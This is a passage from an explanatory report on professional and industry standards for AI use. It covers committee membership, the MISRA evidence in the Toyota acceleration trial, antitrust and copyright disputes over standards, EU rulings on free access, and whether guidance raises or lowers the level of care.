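| RICS | Yes, in writing and in advance | Yes, several | No, but it can take away the title of chartered surveyor |
| PEGNL | Yes, if AI materially influences the work | Yes, of the tool, its role and the checks | Yes |
| Engineers and Geoscientists BC | No explicit rule | Yes, if AI produces results or informs design decisions | Yes |
| Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors | Not addressed | Not addressed | Yes |
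| NSPE | Only if the contract requires it | Not addressed, apart from technical citations | No |
| ASCE | Not addressed | Not addressed | No |
| ACEC | No, but firms may wish to consider it | No, but firms may consider documenting sources | No |

If an engineer in Texas had missed the rot with the same tool, the buyer's lawyers would have few AI documents to demand and would have to rely mainly on experts. The engineer would also have less evidence that anyone had considered the dark photographs.

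### The coding guidelines in the Toyota trial

An American jury has heard experts measure a company's work against voluntary software guidelines written by a practitioner committee. The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA), a group of carmakers, suppliers and engineers, wrote the guidelines for programs in C, a language used in many cars' control systems. C code can compile and still behave unpredictably, and MISRA's rules forbid many of the practices that cause this. One rule bans a function from calling itself, because repeated calls can use up the computer's memory. The 1998 edition had 93 required and 34 advisory rules, but the "required" rules bound only companies that claimed to follow MISRA, and no law obliged a carmaker to do so.

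In 2007 Jean Bookout, aged 76, was leaving an Oklahoma freeway in a 2005 Toyota Camry when the car sped down the off-ramp and crashed, seriously injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz (Middleboro Review, *Embedded Expert*, 2013). Bookout and Schwarz's estate sued. Toyota replied that the throttle system had no defect and that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal, according to a law firm's account quoted in Shreve's *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)* (2013). During the Oklahoma trial, Claims Journal (2013) reported that Toyota had won both of the earlier injury cases that reached a jury after its recalls.

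Two software experts testified for the claimants in October 2013. Michael Barr, whose team had examined Toyota's source code, argued that a software malfunction could open the throttle without the driver's input and that the car's fail-safes would not reliably detect it. His team counted about 80,000 violations of the MISRA coding rules, according to EDN's *Toyota's killer firmware*. Toyota's internal coding rules included only 11 of the MISRA rules, and its code broke five of those.

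Philip Koopman, an academic specialist in software safety, criticised Toyota's engineering process and presented MISRA's rules as accepted, though voluntary, industry practice. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) describes an industry rule of thumb that predicts three minor bugs and one major bug for every 30 violations. For 80,000 violations, it would predict about 2,700 major bugs, which shows how crude the measure is. A programmer can break a rule thousands of times through one harmless habit, and a count of violations does not identify the fault that caused a particular crash.

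The jury found for the claimants, awarded $1.5 million in compensation for each victim and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", according to Barr's own account in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). Juries do not give reasons, so we cannot know how much the MISRA evidence influenced the verdict. It was one part of a broad criticism of the software. Barr also told the jury that the code had about 11,000 global variables, which many parts of a program can change, and that 67 functions were too complex to test. His theory of how the throttle could fail did not depend on MISRA. NASA engineers had studied Toyota's software earlier without finding a specific defect that caused unintended acceleration, so the jury had to decide whether Barr had found one.

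MISRA probably helped the claimants in a more limited way. Few jurors can judge source code, but jurors can understand that a company broke its own industry's rules. Toyota could answer that the guidelines were voluntary, but it was harder to explain why its code broke nearly half of the MISRA rules it had chosen for itself.

The case is an imperfect guide to claims against surveyors and engineers, because it concerned a product. Clark Hill's lawyers point out that product cases can depend on what was technically and economically feasible, whereas a professional only has to match competent peers. A published coding rule is good evidence that safer code was feasible, but weaker evidence that most competent engineers followed the rule. The parties settled before the jury could consider punitive damages, so no appeal court reviewed how the experts had used the guidelines.

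## Who sits on the committees, and whose interests do they serve?

Carmakers and their suppliers helped write the coding rules that experts used against Toyota in Oklahoma, so a standard written by an industry can be used against one of its members. Such a standard can also be too lenient on all of them. Outsiders have to judge that risk partly by who wrote it, and some organisations publish much more about authorship than others.

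### The authors and their employers

RICS is one of the more open bodies. Pullinger and Rowlands list the eight members of the surveyors' working group with their employers, which include the AI consultancy Artefact, the construction consultancy Gleeds and the property firms Savills and Omega RE. One member worked for the Diriyah Company, a Saudi developer that commissions huge building projects, so large clients arguably had a voice. Nobody on the list represented home buyers, who might pay for a survey only once or twice in their lives.

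COSO no longer relies on a single audit firm to write its AI guidance. Three employees of Deloitte, which audits companies and advises them on technology, wrote its 2021 paper on AI, according to *Considering Recent COSO Guidance*, an article from the American accountants' society TSCPA. The 2026 guidance on generative AI had five authors: three academics, an employee of EY, which tests companies' controls as an auditor, and an employee of Meta, whose controls auditors test. COSO credits one of the academics, David Wood, with leading the project. None of the five came from an investors' group, although investors are the main readers of audited accounts.

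It is harder to find out who shaped the bank framework. Besides the financial institutions, Illinois Lawyer Now mentions American and international agencies, federal and state regulators, and "other key stakeholders". Those stakeholders may include consumer groups, but the description does not identify any.

The people who would suffer from an AI tool's mistakes are mostly missing from these committees, or at least not visible on them. A home buyers' representative might have objected that RICS lets firms use AI without giving clients a way to opt out. Borrowers might have asked the banks to limit wrongly refused loans. The loan officers who review an AI tool's refusals might have asked how many cases one person can check properly in a day. Surveyors and bankers can think of these points, but they have less reason to insist on them. Medicine did slightly better because patient groups belonged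 to the coalition behind the hospital guidance, though its advice on telling patients about AI is still vague.

### A barrister who worked on two texts

The same person can help write more than one of these documents. Matthew Lavy KC was the barrister in the surveyors' working group, and he later chaired the team that drafted the Legal Statement, according to his chambers in 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). The Statement adds weight to all professional bodies' guidance, including the surveyors' guidance Lavy helped write, because it directs judges to such guidance when they decide whether a professional was negligent.

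An innocent explanation is that few barristers know both software and professional negligence well, and each body would naturally look for one who did. English judges had already weighed guidance for decades, so the Statement did not invent its role. Lavy was also one of several drafters, and the taskforce includes three senior judges, as 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published* notes.

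The overlap in drafters still affects how much weight each text deserves. Both texts emphasize written decisions on whether an AI output is reliable, so a judge might think that two independent bodies had reached the same view. Several lawyers may well have reached it separately, because the rule is sensible, but outsiders cannot tell. Both bodies publish their drafters' names, so a lawyer could at least question their independence in court.

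### What a European standard can do for a company

The EU has given one private committee's work much more legal force than any of these texts have. For example, the AI Act treats scoring loan applicants as a high-risk use, so a company that sells banks a model for this has to manage the risk of discrimination and train the model on representative data. Legislators left private standards bodies to specify how representative the data must be and how much bias is too much, in harmonised standards written at the European Commission's request.

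The European Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A company may still prove its compliance in another way, but few will choose to because they would have to build the whole argument themselves. Most suppliers of high-risk systems will also assess their own compliance, so an outside certifier may not check the loan model before banks start using it.

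In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, for the AI standards. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them. None had been cited by February 2026, when the Commission described the work as late. Legislators have since amended the act, which will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

### Counting the members of JTC 21

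CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Their code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or employer without consent when they use information from meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates business lobbying, tried to reconstruct the list by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and adding others whom colleagues or conference pages described as members. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, or 55 per cent in total. The group also counted the members of three national committees that feed into JTC 21.

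| Committee | People counted | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16% | 9% |
| France | Not given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | More than half | About a fifth | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people | Not given | Not given |

The national figures are more reliable because those bodies publish who takes part. The JTC 21 figure depends on people declaring their membership online, and the Commission estimated that the committee had more than 200 experts. Consultants who sell advice on AI rules gain from advertising a seat on the committee, which is an obvious reason to expect a bias in who declared membership, although the campaigners saw none.

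European Commission (2025), a written reply to the campaigners, described inclusiveness as a priority. The Commission then accepted that industry still supplied most of the participants. But a year later it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that a questionnaire within the committee had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot see how many members answered.

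Both counts could be roughly right if the questionnaire treated some consultants as independent. Without the 24 consultants, the corporate share of the campaigners' sample falls from 55 to 38 per cent. Who a consultant works for matters more than how the consultant is classified, and JTC 21's members do not have to disclose their clients.

The number of members also doesn't show who does the work. An officer in one national committee told the campaigners that about twenty people kept track of the drafts and at most five wrote them. By that measure small businesses have some influence, because their European association leads the working group on standards for risk management and quality management. Unions, consumers and environmental groups also take part. Only the national bodies vote on the final text, so none of these associations can.

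The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 gives a better idea of who has influence. Large American technology companies wanted to use it as the European standard on quality management, according to an expert who worked on both the international and the European texts. A Microsoft employee edited both standards. But ISO/IEC 42001 mainly covers risks to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. A loan-scoring company could manage risks to itself well and still refuse many creditworthy applicants, if refusing them cost it little.

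The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this purpose, and the committee went through it line by line to decide what to keep. The argument over the standard delayed the work by more than a year. Companies had therefore supplied the starting point for the European text, but the Commission prevented them from supplying the rest.

### Why insiders tend to get the rules they want

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, gives the classic explanation. A rule may be worth millions to each of a few firms and cost each member of the public a few dollars, so the firms organise and the public hardly notices. Stigler concluded that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He was writing about the state, but firms can shape a private committee's rules more easily because they do not have to persuade an official first. If the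 bank framework had set a maximum error rate for chatbots, every bank would have had to pay for better testing. A customer who lost $450 because of a wrong answer about a stolen card is unlikely to join a standards committee.

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Büthe and Mattli studied private rule-making at ISO, IEC and the body that writes international accounting standards, and surveyed American and European firms. Nearly everyone gains from having a common standard, but firms disagree about which one, because the company whose existing practice becomes the standard changes nothing while its rivals pay to adapt. Büthe and Mattli found that money and technical skill were not enough to win these disputes. Firms also had to learn of proposals early and get their country to present a single position.

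ISO and IEC give each country one member. This worked better for European countries, where a single national body collected firms' views, than for the United States, where hundreds of standards organisations compete. American firms often learned about proposals too late. They did better in accounting, where the United States had one dominant standard-setter.

American technology companies should therefore be at a disadvantage in a committee made up of European national bodies. They have reduced this disadvantage by joining several of those bodies through their local offices. Nearly a quarter of the corporate members that Corporate Europe Observatory identified worked for American companies. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made the same point and later turned out to have "the same line manager". The story is hard to check, but it is what we would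 expect from a well-organised multinational under Büthe and Mattli's theory.

Insiders can make a standard weak, which saves all of them money, or make it hard for a rival to meet, as officials feared the health coalition would do to start-ups. American courts have mostly dealt with the second kind of abuse.

### Two antitrust cases

American antitrust law lets a company sue competitors for triple damages if they conspire to shut it out of a market. In the 1980s the Supreme Court applied this law to two private codes that many states had adopted.

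*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned the boiler code that began with ASME's 1911 committee. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In 1971 a smaller company, Hydrolevel, won an important customer with a device that acted after a short delay. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice-president, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code, and its chairman, T. R. Hardin, worked for the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company.

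The two men helped McDonnell & Miller word a letter asking ASME about such delays. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who himself drafted a reply warning that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then used the reply to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's device did not comply with the code.

The Court held ASME liable by six votes to three because the two men had appeared to act for it. The society had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. Justice Blackmun called ASME "in reality an extra-governmental agency" and reasoned that liability would encourage such organisations to supervise their volunteers.

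Hydrolevel's rival only needed to control an answer about what the boiler code meant, without changing the code. Most AI guidance is vaguer than a boiler code, so whoever answers members' questions about "material impact" or an "appropriate" test has a similar opportunity.

*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote at the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes a model electrical code. In 1980 its members voted on whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in a building. Steel conduit makers followed the association's rules but paid more than $100,000 to bring in 230 new members to vote against the proposal. Allied Tube alone recruited 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

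Allied Tube argued that it had been trying to influence the governments that adopt the code, and American law normally protects lobbying from antitrust claims. The Court rejected the argument by seven votes to two. It held that this protection does not cover a company with a financial interest and a vote on a private standard when the standard itself does harm in the market.

The ruling was narrow. Companies may still lobby governments to adopt a code, sit on committees and argue for their own products with accurate evidence. A 2004 act of Congress later reduced the risk for standards organisations. An organisation that notifies the government of its activities normally pays only actual damages, but companies that take part do not get this protection.

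An AI supplier might face an antitrust claim if it packed a committee to pass a rule that only its own product could meet. Someone harmed by a lax rule would have a much weaker claim, because antitrust law protects competition. A control objective that every bank and supplier can easily meet shuts nobody out of the market, even if it does little for borrowers.

### How the committees answer their critics

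Defenders of these committees usually point first to the need for expertise. The Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications requires people who know the technology, and that companies will be the standards' main users. It also refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI supplier. That is a good reason to let suppliers take part but a poor one for keeping their names secret. RICS and COSO both publish their authors' employers and still find people willing to write.

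Speed is another argument, and it holds better for small groups. Five authors wrote COSO's guidance on generative AI without the formal process that the 2013 framework went through. JTC 21, with its many experts and national votes, has not been fast. Open participation takes time, although the delay to ISO/IEC 42001 came from companies that wanted to reuse a text they already had.

Anyone can also comment on a European standard before it becomes final. In their reply to the Ombudsman, CEN and CENELEC said that each draft goes to a public enquiry and that they had made unusual efforts to explain the AI work, including a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation, explains that the enquiry is open even to people who do not belong to their national standards body.

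A public enquiry is a safeguard against obvious mistakes, but it comes after others have decided on the structure. Kris Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties who took part in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company with an internal policy can offer it before anything has been drafted and so "set the frame". Experts usually pay their own travel costs. The EU helps with grants, including about €366,000 a year to the unions' confederation, but that has to cover the confederation's work on standards for every kind of product.

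Finally, defenders ask who else would write the rules. In American banking, no official body had written detailed guidance on generative AI when the industry published its framework. In Europe, the AI Act allows the Commission to issue its own "common specifications" if the standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, though it was considering guidance to fill the gap. Officials might not write better rules anyway, since Stigler's argument was originally about them and companies lobbied heavily over the AI Act itself.

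A public body can still check what a private committee produces. The Commission used to rely on the consultancy EY to assess draft standards, but several people from EY sit on JTC 21, so the Commission is using its own staff for the AI standards. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found, among other problems, that the technical requirements had the wrong level of detail.

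Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the standard-setting process was secretive and unbalanced. On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration, partly because the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them (summarised in European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open.

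## What changes when the text has to be bought?

The European Ombudsman's inquiry dealt with how openly committees write AI standards. People also need access to the finished text, but many standards organisations fund their work by selling copies. A surveyor's client can download the RICS standard for free, whereas a borrower who wants to know what her bank's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means has to buy the standard or trust someone's summary of it.

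### Which texts are free

Most guidance written specifically about AI is free to read. Of the older, more general frameworks it builds on, NIST's is free, while COSO and ISO sell theirs. The table shows the situation in 2026.

| Document | Free to read? | Price or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Yes | Free to copy |
| Surveyors' AI standard (RICS) | Yes | Copying needs permission or a licence |
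| Hospital guidance and playbooks (Joint Commission, CHAI) | Yes | None for readers |
| Hospital certification requirements (Joint Commission) | In outline | Access to the full requirements is unclear |
| Bank framework (Cyber Risk Institute) | Yes | None for readers |
| COSO's guidance on generative AI, 2026 | Yes | None for readers |
| COSO's internal control framework, 2013 | Summary only | Sold |
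| AIUC-1 | Yes | Companies pay for certification |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Sample pages only | CHF 225 from ISO in June 2026 |

The Joint Commission has publicly described the five areas of its AI certificate, but it is unclear whether outsiders can read the full requirements without applying. It sold its accreditation manuals for decades.

COSO gives away the 2026 paper but sells the 2013 framework whose principles the paper applies. A free summary of the framework lists the principles, but auditors work from the full text.

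National standards bodies sell their own, nearly identical editions of ISO/IEC 42001 at different prices. The German edition costs €257.60 with tax, according to DIN Media's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023-12* (2023). Intertek Inform's *NS-ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) lists a Norwegian edition in English at $137.86 before tax. The British edition of the European version costs $431.86, according to en-standard.eu's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), and the buyer may print one copy. Someone who knows how similar the editions are can pay less than a third of what someone else pays.

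A standard that is free to read can still restrict reuse. Pullinger and Rowlands' standard carries a notice that forbids reproducing any part of it without RICS's written permission or a licence, unless the document itself allows it. This doesn't affect a surveyor who simply follows the standard, but a company that wanted to sell software with the RICS requirements built in as a checklist would probably need a licence.

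### Who feels the cost

For a bank or a large hospital network, the CHF 225 price of ISO/IEC 42001 is trivial compared with the auditor's fees and weeks of staff time that certification takes, but it matters more to a sole practitioner. An engineer in Newfoundland can read the provincial regulator's AI guideline for free, but has to buy ISO/IEC 42001 to find out what one of the guideline's minimum steps involves. Related standards cost extra. ISO's *AI and information security management package*, which combines ISO/IEC 42001 with the information security standard, costs CHF 342 after a 10 per cent discount.

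Having to buy the text affects claimants early, when a lawyer must decide whether there is a case, often without knowing which of several standards matters. Once a case is under way, the lawyer can buy the relevant standard, and English law lets people copy a protected text for court proceedings. Some sellers rent out the text for a quick check before then. A Czech reseller's listing, technickenormy.cz's *BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), offered an hour's reading for €22.23 and a day's for €66.69, against €222.31 to keep a copy. An hour is enough to find one clause, but hardly enough to compare the standard's 51 pages with a company's policies.

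Journalists and researchers usually want to compare several standards, so they have to buy each one, and licence terms often stop them from sharing what they bought. A reporter investigating an accident needs the text of the standard to find out whether anyone departed from it.

The borrower in the opening example would learn less than she hoped from paying CHF 225 for the text, because the bank sets its certificate's scope and its own error limits and does not have to publish either. The bank framework has the same limitation, even though it is free to read. Free access to the text would save her the fee, but the bank could still withhold its scope and error limits.

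### Buying the law in the United States

The objection to selling a text is much stronger when the text is part of the law, because people may have to pay to find out what the law requires. Legislators and regulators often incorporate a private standard by reference without reprinting it, as American states did with the boiler code. A federal agency that does this has to make sure the standard is "reasonably available" to the people it affects. The government keeps a copy that people can inspect in Washington, and agencies have generally accepted that a standard on sale at a reasonable price meets the condition.

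In 2002 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for Peter Veeck, who had put two Texas towns' building codes online. The towns had adopted a model code that a private organisation wrote and sold. The judges held that once a town enacted the code, it became law that anyone could copy freely.

Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit run by the campaigner Carl Malamud, tried the same thing on a much larger scale. Between 2012 and 2014 it posted hundreds of standards that governments had incorporated into law. Many came from the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM), the National Fire Protection Association, and a society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, and the three sued for breach of copyright in 2013. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which filed a brief in the case on behalf of journalists, explains in *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org*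 that such standards impose duties on manufacturers, landlords, employers and others.

The case was decided on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without the owner's consent. According to a U.S. Copyright Office summary, the trial judge assessed each work separately and found fair use where the law had incorporated the standard and infringement where it had not. On 12 September 2023, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia agreed that posting the incorporated standards was fair use.

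The appeal judges gave several reasons:

- Public.Resource.Org made no money from the copies and posted them to tell people what the law was.
- The standards had the force of law, which put them at the edge of what copyright protects.
- A reader needed the whole of an incorporated standard, so copying all of it was justified.
- The organisations had not proved that the copies damaged their sales, even though the copies had been online for years. ASTM's sales had grown in that time.

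The organisations already let people read many of the standards free on their websites, but the judges noted that readers could not search or print those pages. The court also noted that standards bodies revise their texts faster than regulators update the law. A citizen who wants to know the law may therefore need an older edition, and a builder who needs the current one still has to buy it.

The judges did not abolish copyright in incorporated standards, and their ruling concerned a non-profit. In October 2024 a federal judge in Philadelphia refused to make UpCodes, a company that publishes building codes for the construction trade, take down ASTM's standards while ASTM's claim against it continued. ASTM appealed. Standards organisations have also asked Congress for help. In July 2024 a majority of the House of Representatives voted for a bill that would preserve copyright in incorporated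 standards if the organisations let the public read them free online. The vote fell short of the two-thirds needed under a fast-track procedure.

These cases do little to help readers of AI guidance, because almost none of it has been incorporated into law. Without incorporation, a text can be almost unavoidable in practice and still be an ordinary copyrighted product. The SEC's rule does not name COSO's 2013 framework, for example, so someone who posted the framework online would struggle to argue that they were publishing the law. The trial judge in the ASTM case found infringement for standards that no law had incorporated.

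Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, fell in between because it made following ISO/IEC 42001 part of a defence rather than a duty. It is uncertain whether an American judge would treat a standard named this way as part of the law.

### Buying the law in Europe

European judges have been more willing to treat voluntary standards as law. In 2018 Public.Resource.Org and an Irish non-profit, Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards related to toy safety and chemicals. The Commission refused because of the standards bodies' copyright and saw no overriding public interest in disclosure (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The EU's General Court upheld the refusal.

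The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed that decision on 5 March 2024. Although nobody has to follow a harmonised standard, the court held that such standards are part of EU law, partly because of the presumption of conformity. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to read the law to know their rights and check whether others are obeying it.

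The two sides disagreed about how much the ruling had changed. CEN and CENELEC stressed in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) that their copyright had survived. According to Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies' funding* (2024), the applicants' lawyers predicted "a full reset of the European Standardisation System", because national bodies could no longer sell texts that the Commission had to give away. The standards bodies were right about the ruling, which left the copyright question open, but the lawyers had a point about money, because few people will pay for a text they can request for free.

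National bodies responded by setting up websites where people can read the standards, and the Commission began to release texts on request. On 27 September 2024 it granted access to international standards owned by ISO and IEC. *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) records that the two organisations asked the General Court to annul that decision. No judgment was known by early December 2026.

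A dispute over cigarettes has since strengthened the case for access to ISO texts. A Dutch foundation that works to prevent youth smoking believed that filter cigarettes exceeded EU limits for tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide. The directive setting these limits refers to ISO's measurement methods, which the EU had not published in its Official Journal. The Dutch authority rejected the foundation's request to act, and Philip Morris and other cigarette makers joined the case, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026).

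On 21 April 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the foundation must be able to consult the methods free of charge. Baldari (2026) reports that any interested party has the same right. IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’* explains that the standards still apply although the EU never published them, and that the EU has to pay for access because its legislators chose to rely on them. *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* (Clarke-Williams, 2026) notes that ISO might have to open many of its standards as a result. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment, again because it left copyright alone.

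The Commission now wants to write the principle into legislation. At a hearing in March, the official in charge of standards policy interpreted the Court's rulings to mean that standards should be "public, free, and accessible", according to the EESC (2026), an EU advisory committee. In October the Commission proposed a regulation that would create repositories of the standards developed under EU law, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments must still approve it.

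If all this holds, people will be able to read the European AI standards for free once the Commission cites them. A rejected loan applicant could then find out how representative a loan model's data should be. The Commission had cited none of these standards by February 2026, so the rulings had not yet made any AI standard free to read. The rulings also do not cover ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission turned down for the AI Act, so national bodies can keep selling it.

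The AI standards may refer to other ISO and IEC texts for definitions or test methods. The Dutch case concerned methods that a directive named directly, and it is less clear whether someone could demand a text cited only in another standard. The October proposal could raise this question more often, because it would allow more use of technical specifications written outside the European system.

Some campaigners want the Court's reasoning to cover drafting too. According to the European Ombudsman, in May 2025 the complainant in the inquiry into AI standards sent the Commission a paper in which a lawyer argued that standard-setting must respect the rule of law, especially transparency and the right to take part. The complainant also requested documents that day under the regulation that Public.Resource.Org had used for the toy standards. Applying the Court's reasoning to drafts would go further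 than the Court has, since a draft has no legal effects until the Commission cites the final version.

### A rule for those who use the text

American health insurers often decide whether to pay for treatment by applying criteria licensed from private publishers, the best known being InterQual and MCG. A doctor might want to send a patient to a rehabilitation hospital after a stroke, while the insurer's criteria point to a cheaper nursing home. For years patients could not look up the criteria in advance. After a refusal, those insured through an employer could normally ask for the criterion behind it.

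Since January 2024, the private Medicare plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's own coverage may apply internal coverage criteria only where Medicare's own rules do not fully settle the matter. A plan must publish those criteria with a summary of the evidence, a list of sources and its reasons for adopting them, even if it licenses them from someone else.

The federal agency put the duty on the insurer, which chose the criteria and profits from applying them, so the agency did not have to decide whether the publishers deserved copyright. InterQual and MCG remained in business, probably because insurers and hospitals pay for the text and also for software that applies the criteria to patients' records.

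Legislators could treat AI the same way, by requiring a bank or hospital that advertises a certificate, or relies on a framework as a legal defence, to publish the criteria and the limits it chose under them. That would help the borrower more than a free copy of ISO/IEC 42001, because she would also learn what error rate her bank accepts. One objection is that banks would choose limits they could defend in public, and these might be vaguer rather than stricter. Publishing the exact thresholds of some systems, such as fraud detection, would also help criminals.

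### Paying for the work another way

Standards bodies argue that if the texts were free, nobody would pay for writing them. Volunteers do most of the drafting, but the bodies employ people to organise meetings, edit the texts, run public enquiries and revise old standards. *Is it really all about the money*, a journal article on the European ruling of 2024, confirms that European standards organisations rely on sales to finance this work, but also reports that scholars received the ruling well.

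The standards bodies' best argument for selling the text is that if they charged participants instead, committees that already have too few outsiders might lose more of them. Large companies could afford the fees, but small firms, unions and consumer groups often could not. A free text could then protect the public less well.

Most of the AI guidance in the table is funded by something other than sales of the text. Taxpayers fund NIST, surveyors' subscriptions support RICS, and AIUC earns money from certification and insurance.

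The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body and large publisher of standards, has found sponsors for some of its texts. It has offered its computer network standards free for more than twenty years, usually after a period on sale. In January 2023 it opened a similar programme for standards on AI ethics and governance, including one on how engineers should deal with ethical concerns during design and another on the transparency of autonomous systems. Sponsors can withdraw, and they are more likely to pay for texts that help their business.

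Standards bodies prefer read-only access as a compromise. CEN and CENELEC (2025) call it "free readability" and want it to coexist with copyright. Readers can check a rule on screen, while companies that need files to search, share and annotate still buy them. This suits a rejected borrower reasonably well, but it suits a researcher much less, and a blind reader hardly at all if the website shows only images of the pages.

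There is little direct evidence on whether free access makes people use a standard more. ASTM's rising sales suggest that free copies need not ruin a publisher, but they do not measure whether more people read the standards. Better evidence comes from Biasi and Moser (2021), who studied a natural experiment during the Second World War. The United States let American publishers reprint German science books without the owners' consent, and the books became much cheaper. Scientists then cited them more, and the increase came largely from those at less wealthy institutions. Small firms and consumer groups might respond to cheaper standards in the same way, although companies often buy a standard because a customer insists on it, whereas scientists choose what to read.

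Sector bodies have borrowed more visibly from NIST's free AI framework than from ISO/IEC 42001, which has to be bought. But NIST's text came out eleven months earlier and has the American government's backing, so price may have had little to do with the difference. The drafters of the bank framework used both, and could easily afford a copy of ISO/IEC 42001.

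## Does such guidance make practice safer?

Free guidance can reach more firms than expensive guidance, but patients, borrowers and house buyers benefit only if the firms that follow it make fewer harmful mistakes. AI guidance is too new for there to be much evidence on this. Researchers have counted deaths, toxic emissions and injuries under older guidance in medicine and industry, and their results vary widely between fields.

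### A floor or a ceiling?

Supporters see guidance as a minimum standard. Many firms are careless because nobody there has thought about a particular risk. The owner of a small surveying practice, for example, may not know that dark photographs cause errors in a defect-detection tool until she reads a warning. Serious accidents are also too rare for one firm to learn much from, but a committee can collect what went wrong at fifty firms and summarise the lessons on one page. Once auditors, insurers and clients start asking about this guidance, the worst firms have to improve or lose work. This benefits their clients most, because those clients were in the most danger.

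Critics expect firms to treat the same guidance as a maximum. A firm that used to test its tools every week, for example, may find that a test every three months satisfies everyone who asks. Further tests cost money, and customers who can see only whether a firm complies will not pay extra for them. Safe-harbour laws further weaken the incentive to do more, because a firm that just meets the named standard gets the same protection as one that goes well beyond it. Staff also spend more time documenting their checks for faults, which leaves less time for the checks themselves.

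Guidance can also keep practice from improving. Suppose a bank finds that a second AI model catches more of its chatbot's wrong answers than tired human reviewers do. If the guidance calls for human review, the bank would have to defend switching to the model to its auditor and its insurer, and it may decide to keep the worse check. A judge can find that a whole trade has been too slow to adopt a safer practice, as Learned Hand did in *The T.J. Hooper*, but only after an accident.

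Invented figures help show when each side is right. Suppose careless firms have 8 incidents per 1,000 jobs, careful firms have 2, and all firms do the same number of jobs. A professional body then publishes guidance, and every firm settles at the level of care it describes, which results in 4 incidents per 1,000 jobs.

| Share of firms that are careless | Incidents before the guidance | Incidents if every firm settles at 4 | Incidents if careful firms stay at 2 |
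|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| One third | 4 | 4 | 2.7 |
| One fifth | 3.2 | 4 | 2.4 |

If careless firms start at 8, the others start at 2, and every firm settles at 4, the guidance helps an industry where half the firms are careless and harms one where only a fifth are. If *s* is the share of careless firms, the guidance breaks even when 8*s* + 2(1 − *s*) = 4, so *s* is one third.

The harm comes entirely from careful firms relaxing. If none relax, the average falls whatever the mix of careful and careless firms, as the last column shows. Even in the trade where a fifth of firms are careless, the guidance does net harm only if more than half of the careful firms relax.

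The example also assumes, more generously, that careless firms really improve. Suppose half of them change only their paperwork and stay at 8. If all the careful firms also relax, the average in the trade where half the firms are careless is 5, the same as at the start. The effect in practice therefore depends on how many careless firms change what they do and how many careful ones relax.

### Monitoring patients under anaesthesia

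Anaesthesia provides the best-known evidence for the floor. An unconscious patient can suffer brain damage within minutes if a breathing tube slips. Until the 1960s, anaesthetists had little more than a blood pressure cuff, a stethoscope and a heart trace to monitor patients. Many new monitors appeared over the next two decades, but doctors' use of them varied widely, according to Islam and Auerbach's chapter *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* in an evidence review for the US government.

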